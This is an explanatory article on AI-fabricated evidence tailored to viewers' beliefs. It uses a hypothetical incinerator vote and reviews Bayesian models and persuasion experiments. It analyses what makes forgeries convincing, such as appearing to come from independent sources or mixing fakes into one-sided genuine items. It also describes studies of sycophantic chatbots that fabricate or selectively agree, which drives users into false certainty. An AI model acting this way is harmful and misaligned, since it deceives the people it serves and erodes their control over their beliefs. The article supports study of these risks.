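# AI-fabricated evidence tailored to what each viewer believes

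## What is personalized synthetic evidence?

Personalized synthetic evidence is an image, video, document, statistic or testimonial made with artificial intelligence (AI), presented as proof of a claim, and tailored to what a particular viewer already believes. It combines forgery, which is much older than computers, with the long-standing practice in political campaigns of telling different groups of voters different things. Generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, pictures, sound or video on request, lets one person do both cheaply for thousands of viewers. The worry is that people will believe a fake that fits their convictions when they would have rejected an ordinary one.

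Synthetic evidence is AI-made material that someone offers as proof, whoever the audience. Tailoring, or personalization, means changing a message to fit what the sender knows about one person. Microtargeting means using data about a person or small group to choose which message they see, and a campaign with four ready-made adverts can do it without AI. A generic message is one version that everybody sees. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive, while misinformation is false content whatever the intent, so a neighbour who forwards a forged report in good faith spreads misinformation. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or imagery that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not.

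### Where the worry came from

Much of the public fear of personalized persuasion goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a brand of the British political consultancy SCL. Bloomberg's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Involved in Brexit Campaign, ICO Says* (2020) recounts that the scandal broke in early 2018 and that Facebook later agreed to a $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, describes in detail what the firm did in its final letter to Parliament, ICO (2020). Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data about their Facebook friends, for a total of up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Kogan used quiz answers and Facebook likes to predict personality traits, including those of friends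 who had never taken the quiz.

Kogan's company passed data on about 30 million registered US voters to SCL. SCL staff matched it to their own voter files and consumer records by name, date of birth and location, scored each person on partisanship and other traits, and grouped similar people as possible targets for political adverts. The ICO found that SCL relied mostly on free, widely used software, that its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the original data, and that some employees doubted the firm's publicity. It could not determine which of Kogan's data, if any, was used in a specific campaign. Because the investigation concerned data protection, it did not establish whether the adverts changed any votes.

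Cambridge Analytica's clients still needed people to write the adverts, a need that large language models have largely removed. A large language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict which fragment of a word comes next. With further training it follows instructions, so it can write a toxicologist's report or a nurse's recollections in seconds, in as many versions as the user wants. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on persuasion by such models, describes them as making personalized messaging inexpensive and scalable, but also notes large studies that found little added value over a strong generic message. Image generators have improved too, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) illustrate in the *International AI Safety Report* with one prompt run through tools from 2022 to 2025. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) calls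 personalization a recurrent concern since Cambridge Analytica.

### Three residents and an incinerator

A hypothetical town must vote on whether to build a waste incinerator. A group that wants to defeat the plan has an AI system and some information about the residents.

Ruth grows vegetables and already intends to vote no on the incinerator, because she expects its chimney to drop dioxins, a family of toxic compounds, onto her soil. The group sends her a lab report that lists high dioxin levels in gardens beside a similar plant. Owen, an angler, is undecided, but he cares about the river more than anything else in the town. He sees a photograph of dead fish below another incinerator's outflow. Dana means to vote yes, because the landfill that the incinerator would replace catches fire most summers and the smoke sets off her son's asthma. She receives a testimonial from a nurse who says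 that asthma admissions at her hospital doubled after an incinerator replaced the local landfill.

No laboratory tested the soil, no camera took the picture, and the nurse does not exist.

The group could have argued instead. "An incinerator needs a steady supply of rubbish, so the town will have less reason to recycle" is an argument: it offers a line of reasoning, and Owen can look for the weak step. Evidence does a different job. At root it is a "reliable sign, symptom, or mark" of something else, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006), as smoke is of fire. One common definition puts this in terms of probability. E is evidence for a hypothesis H if and only if

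P(H | E) > P(H),

that is, if H is more probable given E than it was without it. P(H), in Ruth's case, is her prior belief: how likely she thinks soil contamination is before the report arrives.

Ruth's forged lab report does not meet this definition for anyone who knows its origin. The group would have produced it whether or not incinerators contaminate gardens, so it does not change the probability that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates evidence that indicates a fact from evidence that makes it reasonable for someone to believe one, and a good forgery is only the second kind. Ruth, who does not know the report's origin, can reasonably believe it and still be wrong. There are two ways to correct her. Somebody can show that the laboratory never ran the test, which removes the report's support for the claim but does not show whether the soil is clean, or can produce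 a genuine test with clean results, which counts directly against the claim.

The three fakes are believable for different reasons. Dana's relies on testimony, which people normally accept by default. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), the philosopher Regina Rini explains that speakers imply they are sincere and competent, and that fear of being known as a liar or a fool helps keep them so. An invented nurse has no reputation to lose. Rini argues that recordings act as a check on testimony. Richard Nixon's aides vouched for his innocence over Watergate until a tape recorded in June 1972 contradicted them, and he resigned within weeks. Her argument concerns audio and video, but Owen's photograph relies on the same habit of trust. The photograph is not a deepfake because no real person appears in it, but a faked clip of the mayor pocketing an envelope would be one. *Deepfakes,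 Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) describes deepfakes as "misleading evidence of events that never took place", and apart from the technology, that description fits all three fakes.

Evidence can mislead people without being forged. *From Hallucination to Scheming*, a 2026 classification of deception by language models, distinguishes fabrication (producing false content), omission (leaving out relevant truths), and pragmatic distortion (making technically true statements that mislead through framing or selective emphasis). If the group circulates a genuine dioxin reading from the one day a filter failed and leaves out the rest of the year, it has told no lie. A fact-checker would have to supply the readings from the rest of the year, whereas a call to the laboratory could expose the falsehood in the forged report. A campaigner who relies on selection is also limited to facts that exist.

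Whether influencing people with fabricated evidence counts as persuasion is partly a matter of definition. Simon reserves the word for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and calls influence by deceit manipulation. Dana can inspect the nurse's story and find the reasoning sound, but she cannot check the false fact it rests on. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines manipulative output to include content that exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to undermine a person's control over their own decisions. Fabricated evidence meets the misrepresentation condition even if it exploits no bias. The same paper acknowledges that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice and uses "persuasion" for both, as experimenters generally do when they report a persuasive effect.

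### What "tailored to beliefs" can mean

Ruth, Owen and Dana each received something fitted to them, but the fitting differs in each case.

Ruth's report confirms what she already thinks. Evidence like this is the easiest to produce, because the group needs to know only which side she is on. It also has little room to change her measured opinion. If she rates her support for the incinerator at 5 out of 100, a forgery can lower it by at most five points, though it might make her angrier, or more likely to vote and to forward the report.

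The group starts from Owen's existing belief that whatever harms the river is bad for the town. The photograph supplies the missing step, that incinerators harm rivers, and he concludes for himself that an incinerator would be bad for the town. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the audience's core moral values, is similar, but it changes which values a policy seems to serve, while Owen's photograph adds a false fact. Reframing was one of eight strategies that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed language models to use in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

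Dana's testimonial answers the reason she gives for her view. *When Information Affects Attitudes*, a 2025 preprint on changing minds with factual counterarguments, calls a belief "focal" if a person describes it as central to an attitude, and "distal" if it bears on the attitude but the person did not mention it. Dana's focal belief is that the incinerator would spare her son the smoke. A forged study of lorry traffic would address a distal belief, and she could accept all of it and still vote yes. To answer a focal belief the group has to know it, so Dana must have written it somewhere or told someone, whereas a chatbot can ask her. In their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues personalized conversations this way, by giving the model each participant's starting attitude score and written explanation of it.

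Personalized synthetic evidence is tailored to what a viewer believes rather than to traits such as age, party or personality. Cambridge Analytica used such traits and had to guess many of them.

### Which comparison matters

Anyone who wants to sway the town has to choose whether to use true or fabricated evidence, and whether to show everybody the same item. These two choices give four combinations.

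| | Generic: everybody sees one version | Tailored: each resident sees a version fitted to them |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | A leaflet with the regulator's real emissions figures goes to every household | Ruth gets the real soil readings, Owen the real river readings, Dana the real hospital figures |
| **Fabricated** | One forged lab report goes to every household | Ruth gets the forged lab report, Owen the fake photograph, Dana the invented nurse |

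Personalized synthetic evidence sits in the bottom right. To learn how much danger the personalization adds, the cell to compare it with is the bottom left, since a group willing to forge could always send one good forgery to everybody. The gain from tailoring is the persuasive effect of the tailored message minus that of an equally good generic one:

gain from tailoring (fakes) = effect(fabricated, tailored) − effect(fabricated, generic).

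A fair test of tailoring compares the tailored fakes with an equally good generic one. If the nurse's story is the strongest of the three fakes, the generic version should be the nurse's story sent to every household. Comparing against a weak leaflet would make tailoring look more effective than it is. Comparing against no message would be even worse, because the result would combine the effect of the fake evidence itself with the effect of tailoring it.

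The top row gives the gain from tailoring true messages. Subtracting that from the gain from tailoring fake ones shows whether fabrication and tailoring strengthen each other or merely add up. Some strengthening is plausible, because an honest campaigner who wants to reach Dana needs a real hospital to have suitable figures, whereas a forger can invent them. Only experiments can show whether people respond to the better fit.

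### How researchers measure persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies with 76,977 UK adults that are a good model of the method. Each participant rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in their own words. A computer randomly assigned participants either to talk with an AI that tried to persuade them or to a control group that had no such conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again. The persuasive effect is the AI group's average final rating minus the control group's, in percentage points (pp). Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance, and the control group accounts for other influences on opinion, such as the day's news or answering the same question twice.

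In an example with invented numbers, average support for building the incinerator after the experiment is 55 in the control group, 49 in the group that saw the generic forgery, and 47 in the group that saw tailored forgeries. The persuasive effect against the plan is 6pp for the generic forgery and 8pp for the tailored ones, so the gain from tailoring is 2pp.

An average shift of ten points on this scale could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. Many of them may have stayed on the side where they began, so the shift doesn't measure changed votes. Simon compares this to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

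Because any sample differs by luck from the wider population, researchers report a 95% confidence interval around each estimate. They calculate it by a method that, over many repetitions of the study, would capture the true value 95 times in 100. If the interval for the 2pp gain ran from −1 to 5, the data would be compatible with no gain at all. Small gains are expensive to pin down. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups is

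people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)².

If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an 8pp effect takes about 160 people in each group, and detecting a 1pp gain takes 10,000. Adjusting for each person's starting attitude, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, reduces these numbers, but a study with a few hundred participants can still easily miss a real gain from tailoring or, by chance, overestimate it several-fold.

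Researchers who measure many outcomes will find something by chance, and may be tempted to present it as what they were looking for all along. Preregistration guards against this by having them publicly file their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect the data. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all three studies and marked which analyses they had added later.

It also matters whether the scale measures a belief, an attitude or a behavior. *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (Albarracín and Zhou, 2025) defines a belief as a probability judgment, an attitude as an evaluation and a behavior as an overt action. The nurse's story might raise Dana's estimate of the asthma risk (a belief) without making her dislike the plan (an attitude). Even if she came to dislike it, she might not go out to vote (a behavior). Some studies measure only perceived persuasiveness,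 which is how convincing people found a message. *Sensed but Not Told* treats this as a separate outcome from attitude change, and cites experiments on charity appeals in which changes to an AI's conversational style altered people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they decided to donate.

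## Why might evidence that fits a person's beliefs convince them more?

A fake that fits its viewer's beliefs might be more convincing because the viewer is less suspicious of it, or because the viewer wants it to be true. Probability theory can describe the effect of suspicion exactly. Psychologists and political scientists have long disputed whether wishes also bias people's judgment.

### How doubt weakens evidence

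Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 strengthens belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 weakens it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Two people can reasonably give the same evidence different ratios, because the ratio depends on what else they believe. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob both see that white is ahead, but Alice thinks Smith has the white pieces and Bob thinks Jones has them. Alice therefore concludes that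 Smith is the stronger player, and Bob concludes that Jones is.

Suppose a leaked inspection report finds that a town's bridge is unsafe. Let a be the chance that such a report would surface if the bridge were unsafe, and b the chance that one would surface through an inspector's mistake if the bridge were sound. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.04, the likelihood ratio a/b is 20. If a resident thought there was a 30% chance that the bridge was unsafe, which is odds of 0.43, the report raises the odds to 8.6, a probability of about 90%.

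The resident may also wonder whether somebody forged the report. Let f be the probability he gives to forgery before he considers what the report concludes, and assume that a forger would produce it whatever the state of the bridge. The likelihood ratio becomes

((1 − f)a + f) / ((1 − f)b + f).

A forger would produce the report in either case, so f adds the same amount to the top and bottom of the fraction and pulls the ratio towards 1. The ratio is about 6 at f = 0.1 and about 1.7 at f = 0.5. The table shows the resulting beliefs of four residents with different starting beliefs. The inputs are illustrative, and the results don't estimate how far real people move.

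| Belief before the report | After it, f = 0 | After it, f = 0.1 | After it, f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 24% | 8% |
| 30% | 90% | 72% | 43% |
| 50% | 95% | 86% | 63% |
| 90% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Tailoring can work by lowering f. A resident who trusts a particular engineering firm may be less suspicious of a report on its letterhead, and one who blames a certain contractor for potholes may not question a report that names the contractor. If such details reduce the 30% resident's f from 0.5 to 0.1, his final belief rises by nearly 30 points, although the report contains no stronger evidence about the bridge. Making the report more alarming would do much less, because the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/f. At f = 0.1, the ratio cannot exceed 10, even for a report that would certainly appear if the bridge were unsafe and could appear only as a forgery if it were sound.

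Evidence barely changes the beliefs of people who deeply distrust its source. The political scientist Alexander Coppock (2019), in a draft of his book *Persuasion in Parallel*, imagines climate sceptics who think there is a 1% chance that global warming is real. They believe scientists would be 99% likely to report warming if it were real and 98% likely if it were not. Reading such a report raises their belief from 1% to only 1.01%. Coppock notes that, with strange enough assumptions, a perfectly consistent Bayesian could treat footage of a rocket launch as a sign that NASA faked the moon landing.

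A person's prior belief in a claim also affects how much they should suspect that the evidence for it is forged. Suppose three residents all start with f = 0.1, but put the chance that the bridge is unsafe at 5%, 30% and 90%. After reading the report, they should put the chance of forgery at 59%, 29% and 13%, respectively. These differences are reasonable because a genuine report of danger is improbable if the bridge is sound, so someone who is confident that it is sound has more reason to suspect a fake.

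The resident who began at 90% is therefore the easiest to fool, but the report shifts his belief by only eight points. To change minds, a forger needs viewers who are unsure about the claim itself and a fake that fits their other beliefs, such as whom to trust and whom to blame.

### Biased assimilation and motivated reasoning

Long before generative AI, psychologists documented that people tend to take agreeable evidence at face value and look for faults in the rest, a tendency called biased assimilation. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford students about capital punishment and selected 48 with strong views, half in favor and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not, along with criticisms of both. The students then rated how convincing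 each study was on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence 1.4 on average and the other −1.8, while opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1.

Part of the reason is that people scrutinize arguments more when they disagree with them. In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their prior beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. A forged document usually has flaws that a careful reader could find, so a forger benefits from matching the reader's beliefs because the reader is then less likely to look for them.

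One explanation for such findings is motivated reasoning. On this theory, people judging evidence want to be accurate, but they also want to reach a welcome conclusion, and sometimes the second goal outweighs the first. A forger who knew what someone hoped was true could then fabricate evidence for it and expect that person to accept it easily.

Coppock argues that people with no such wish could show the same pattern. He imagines climate sceptics judging the quality of a study. They think only 5% of studies are good, and that a good study has a 1% chance of finding climate change to be real, while a poor one has a 95% chance. Under Bayes' rule, a study that finds climate change to be real then has a 0.05% chance of being good, and a study that finds it to be a hoax has a 51% chance. The sceptics apply the same rule to both studies, and their low opinion of the unwelcome one follows from mistaken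 starting assumptions.

The theoretical paper *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* makes the point more general. In its model, people have both accuracy goals and a pull towards preferred conclusions, and anyone subject to that pull has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" who would hold identical beliefs after any piece of evidence. Comparing how Democrats and Republicans react to the same news therefore cannot reveal whether either group's wishes influence its reasoning. Likewise, a Bayesian explanation of a result does not prove that wishes played no part.

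The difference between the two explanations matters to a forger when evidence is plausible but unwelcome. A father who dreads infection would find a notice of meningitis at his son's school believable, but he would not want it to be true. He will accept a forged notice quickly if his suspicion depends on plausibility, as the Bayesian account holds, but he will question it if his suspicion depends on what he hopes. The Bayesian account therefore implies that fears are as useful to a forger as hopes.

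### The reply that people update in parallel

More surprisingly, Lord and colleagues also reported that after reading the same mixed evidence, supporters of the death penalty said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against. If unwelcome evidence regularly had this effect, a generic forgery would harden opposition in half its audience, and a forger would have to tailor evidence just to avoid harming the cause.

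Jern and colleagues show that even this result could be rational. Suppose people expect researchers' findings to match the researchers' own beliefs, and each side thinks most experts disagree with it. Supporters of the death penalty will then attribute an unfavorable study to the researchers' bias, but treat a favorable one as evidence strong enough to overcome that bias. Opponents will do the reverse, and the two sides' views will grow further apart.

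The students' opinions may not have actually moved apart. The 1979 study had no control group, and it asked students to describe how their own opinions had changed. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, instead randomly assigned people to different evidence and compared the groups afterwards. Their three experiments covered gun control (2,122 Americans), the minimum wage (1,170) and capital punishment (683). Of 24 estimated effects on supporters and opponents, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of the 24 were statistically significant. In an appendix, Guess and Coppock (2020) look separately at 118 participants who, like the Stanford students, saw one study on each side. These participants also reported moving apart when asked to describe their own change. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already concluded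 that polarization after mixed evidence does occur, but infrequently.

Two of these three experiments in effect used forged evidence. The gun control graphs came from a fictitious academic article, and the capital punishment studies were updated versions of the ones invented in 1979. The 118 people who saw one capital punishment study on each side again found the one that fit their beliefs more convincing, but across the whole experiment both sides' belief in deterrence moved by similar amounts. Among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty, those who read two studies finding deterrence rated their belief in it about one point higher on a seven-point scale than those who read two studies finding the opposite. Attitudes to the death penalty itself moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

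The gun control experiment also illustrates how little confirming evidence can increase support that is already high. About 93% of participants who had favored stricter laws still did so when they saw no evidence. Invented evidence for stricter laws raised this by one percentage point, while invented evidence against them lowered it by eight.

Coppock (2021), in a later draft of the book, extends the argument to 23 experiments and calls the pattern "persuasion in parallel". People in opposing groups begin far apart but respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount. The typical shift is about five percentage points, of which a third to a half remains after ten days. In its strictest form, where every message has the same effect on everybody, this claim would make tailoring pointless, because the best message for one person would be the best for all.

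Coppock does not argue that persuasion moves everyone by exactly the same amount, and his own data are consistent with some gain from tailoring. In one experiment, people read a newspaper article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, argued for a flat income tax. Among 860 online participants, the article moved Republicans 1.13 points towards a flat tax on a seven-point scale and Democrats 0.54 points. Coppock reasonably describes this as movement in parallel, since both groups moved in the same direction, but the effect on Republicans was about twice as large, which would matter to someone deciding whom to target. Among 518 policy professionals, the gap was smaller (0.52 against 0.29) and could easily be due to chance.

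He also excludes group cues, which are information about which groups support a position. Learning that congressional Republicans back a bill usually raises support among Republican voters and lowers it among Democrats. A forged endorsement is a group cue, so a forger would have more reason to tailor endorsements to viewers than statistics.

### What happens when the evidence keeps coming

A forger can be much more convincing by making several fakes appear to come from unconnected people. Suppose the 30% resident sees two reports that the bridge is unsafe, both at f = 0.1. If he treats them as independent, he multiplies by 6 twice and ends at about 94%. If he realizes that both came from the same sender, and so are either both genuine or both forged, he ends at only about 74%. The second report adds very little in that case because it doesn't help him tell whether the sender is honest.

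Recent work on chatbots describes a related process. Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users and validating what they say. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a user who forms a hypothesis from some initial data d₀ and tells it to a chatbot. The chatbot replies with an example d₁ of the sort that would occur if the hypothesis were true, and the user mistakes it for an ordinary observation of the world. Averaged over all the hypotheses a user might have stated and all the examples the chatbot might have given, the probability of any hypothesis h ends where it started:

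E[P(h | d₀, d₁)] = P(h | d₀).

Users as a group learn nothing, but each one receives one supporting example after another and becomes steadily more certain of the hypothesis they happened to start with. The only mistake users make in the model is about how the chatbot chooses its examples; they don't engage in wishful thinking.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Over three rounds, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them more sequences that obeyed the rule. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12 from a chatbot instructed to confirm guesses, or 2-8-14 from one instructed to contradict them.

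| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as much harm as the one told to confirm guesses, even though every sequence it showed was a true example of the rule. But the experiment used a low-stakes number puzzle, and political convictions might be harder to shift than a guess about numbers. Missing data also limit the experiment, since 16.1% of the people who saw random sequences gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

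In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated longer conversations in which the chatbot could also lie. The user starts undecided between two hypotheses, one true and one false, and states an opinion in each of 100 rounds. The chatbot has two relevant facts. Each time, it either mentions one impartially or, with a probability the researchers varied, says whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, true or not. A "catastrophic" spiral occurs when she becomes at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis. This almost never happened in 10,000 simulated conversations with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that always flattered her. Random fabrications also misled users, but fabrications chosen to agree with them misled more at every rate of sycophancy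 tested.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the number of spirals but did not end them, because it could still choose which facts to mention. Making the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced them. With these wary users, spirals became more common as sycophancy rose to moderate levels, then rarer once it passed about 60%, since a user who hears nothing but agreement realizes the chatbot is sycophantic. Selected truths misled these users more often than fabrications did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection leaves fewer statistical traces. A forger with a suspicious audience might therefore do better to mix a few fakes into a stream of genuine but one-sided items.

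The simulated chatbot is not designed to promote a particular conclusion, so it drives some users towards the truth and others away from it. A forger would use a similar stream of evidence to promote a chosen conclusion to people who already lean towards it.

Ordinary Bayesian models cannot explain every kind of drift. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out that these models require a person's current opinion to equal their best estimate of their future opinion. If a standard Bayesian knew that tomorrow's news would push her to the left, she would already have moved there. Yet people can often predict which way their social circle or news feed will shift their opinions. These people either misunderstand how the evidence reaches them, as the users in Batista and Griffiths's model do, or don't follow the standard rules for updating beliefs.

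### Who should move most, and when tailoring should backfire

For an item with likelihood ratio L, the belief that rises by the most percentage points is one that starts at

1 / (1 + √L).

At f = 0.1, where L is about 6, the item shifts belief most in people who start at 29%, and it takes them to 71%. At f = 0.5, it shifts belief most in people who start at 43%, and it takes them only to 57%. The most movable people should therefore be undecided or mildly opposed to the claim, and close to undecided if they doubt the item. They should also have few beliefs that conflict with the rest of the fake and no easy way to tell that several items came from the same sender.

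Tailoring should backfire when people notice it. A message that seems based on too much knowledge of its reader, or that suits him suspiciously well, can raise f instead of lowering it. Suppose the 30% resident gives a generic forgery an f of 0.25, which takes him to 57%. A tailored version takes him to 72% if he does not notice the tailoring (f = 0.1) and to 43% if he does (f = 0.5). With these figures, the tailored version is more convincing on average only if no more than about half of such residents notice the tailoring. A forger with poor data about people will also send some of them fakes fitted to beliefs they do not hold.

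In this model, a fake that people see through has no effect on their beliefs, because the model assumes a forger would produce it whatever the truth. But some viewers may think that people forge evidence only when they have no real evidence. In that case f drops out of the top of the fraction but stays in the bottom, and with the same a and b the ratio falls below 1 once f passes 43%. When f is 50%, the resident who began at 30% ends at 25%, so the fake has made him less worried about the bridge.

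## Does tailoring a message to who someone is make it more persuasive?

Tailoring a message to a person's age, party or personality seems to make it more persuasive, but the average gain in the largest set of experiments was less than half a percentage point. Researchers have mostly tested messages that they did not design to deceive, so their results describe what an honest campaigner could gain, for example by sending an angler real river readings instead of sending everyone the regulator's leaflet.

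### Early studies disagreed

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested political targeting without generative AI in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They showed ready-made political messages to one sample of people, used machine learning to estimate which message worked best on which kind of person, and then tested targeting based on those estimates against two simpler strategies. When all the messages concerned the same policy, targeting was at least 70% more persuasive on average. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies they studied, and targeting by more than one trait had no detectable extra benefit.

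Language models made it possible to write a new message for each person instead of choosing from existing ones. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small experiments with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT wrote to match a person's personality, ideology or moral values had more influence than messages that did not match. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found a similar advantage for political adverts matched to personality. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no advantage in an experiment with 8,587 people. Tailored messages from GPT-4 moved opinion by 4.83pp and untailored ones by 6.20pp, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

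In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about the person it was debating, such as age, gender and party, the odds that this person ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than after a debate with a human.

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Matz and colleagues and Simchon and colleagues relied largely on perceived persuasiveness, while Hackenburg and Margetts measured people's opinions. The 81% figure compares GPT-4 using personal data with a human, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 has over people for reasons other than tailoring. GPT-4 also did somewhat better than humans without the personal data, though that difference could be due to chance. The gain from tailoring is the difference between GPT-4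 with the data and GPT-4 without it, and 900 people spread over several conditions are too few to measure it precisely.

### Tailored and generic messages from the same model

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared tailored and generic messages more directly. Its two preregistered experiments, run in the United States in May 2024, covered immigration (1,862 people) and politics in school classrooms (1,819 people). Each participant first answered questions about the issue. GPT-4 then argued against the participant's position in one of four ways, while two control groups read or chatted about board games.

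One group read a single generic message. Another read a single message that GPT-4 had written after seeing the participant's self-reported age, gender, race, religion, income, occupation, home city, party, ideology and other details. GPT-4 had instructions to use these details without mentioning them. The other two groups had a six-turn conversation with the model, which argued directly in one group and used motivational interviewing in the other. In this counselling technique, the interviewer asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change.

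Argyle and colleagues found that the generic message, the tailored message and the direct argument had similar effects. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no clear effect on attitudes to immigration. The researchers had predicted that the generic message would do worst and the motivational interview best. The persuasive effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. No approach clearly beat the others among people who began on the left, on the right or in the middle of each issue.

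These experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 percentage points between approaches, so they are good evidence against a large gain from tailoring. They cannot distinguish a gain of half a point from none. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a gain of 0.43 points takes about 54,000 people in each group, or fewer if the analysis adjusts for starting attitudes.

### The largest test

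Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 participants, enough to measure a gain that small. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers 707 political issues and 19 language models, from small ones that anyone can download and run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In each study, a computer decided at random whether the AI could use the participant's personal data.

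The researchers tried three ways of using the data. In the simplest, used in the first study, they put the participant's starting attitude and explanation into the prompt, the written instructions the model receives before a conversation.

The second way was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. The researchers trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study. About half of these came with the participant's data, which included their starting attitude and explanation, age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their attitude and how important the issue was to them.

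The third used a reward model, a separate AI system that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's view. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. For a random half of participants, the reward model could use all of their personal data in making this choice.

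On average, personal data added 0.43 percentage points (pp) to the AI's persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Without the data the effect was 8.5pp, so tailoring made the AI about 5% more persuasive. The average combines 11 estimates for different studies, models and training methods. They range from −0.20 to 0.94pp, and only four have confidence intervals that exclude zero. The two highest, 0.89 and 0.94pp, come from downloadable models whose replies a reward model had chosen. The same approach with commercial models gave 0.78pp in one study and 0.35pp in the next, neither clearly different from zero, so it is unclear whether more sophisticated tailoring works better.

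Other changes mattered more:

| Change to the AI | Persuasive effect without the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Using the participant's personal data | 8.5pp | 0.43pp |
| Ten times more computation in training (a projection) | 10.6pp | 1.59pp |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.34pp | 2.26pp |
| Using a reward model to choose replies (downloadable models) | 7.3pp | 2.32pp |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 6.1pp | 2.94pp |

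The result in the last row conflicts with that of Argyle and colleagues, who found no benefit from conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had many more participants and let conversations run to ten turns instead of stopping at six, but it is not clear which difference explains the conflict.

Developers' choices in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, mattered even more. OpenAI released versions of GPT-4o in August 2024 and March 2025 that are probably about the same size, but the later one was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive, eight times the gain from personal data. In the most striking case of deliberate training for persuasion, a reward model raised the effect of a small downloadable model from 5.9 to 9.0 percentage points, about the same as the August version of GPT-4o.

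### What worked instead of tailoring

The prompt in the third row of the table, one of eight strategies that the researchers assigned at random, told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. It raised the persuasive effect to 10.60 percentage points, from 8.34 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible.

Two of the other strategies, moral reframing and deep canvassing, depend much more on who the listener is. Deep canvassing draws out the listener's views before offering any arguments. Moral reframing did 0.78 percentage points worse than the basic instruction, and deep canvassing did 1.53 points worse. These results apply to chatbots using the strategies, and the researchers acknowledge that people may find an AI's sympathetic listening less convincing than a human's.

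To find out why the facts prompt worked, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more of these claims also persuaded more, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 percentage points of extra persuasion. By that estimate, using personal data adds as much persuasion as between one and two extra claims. The estimate is rough because it comes from comparing strategies, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims while keeping everything else fixed.

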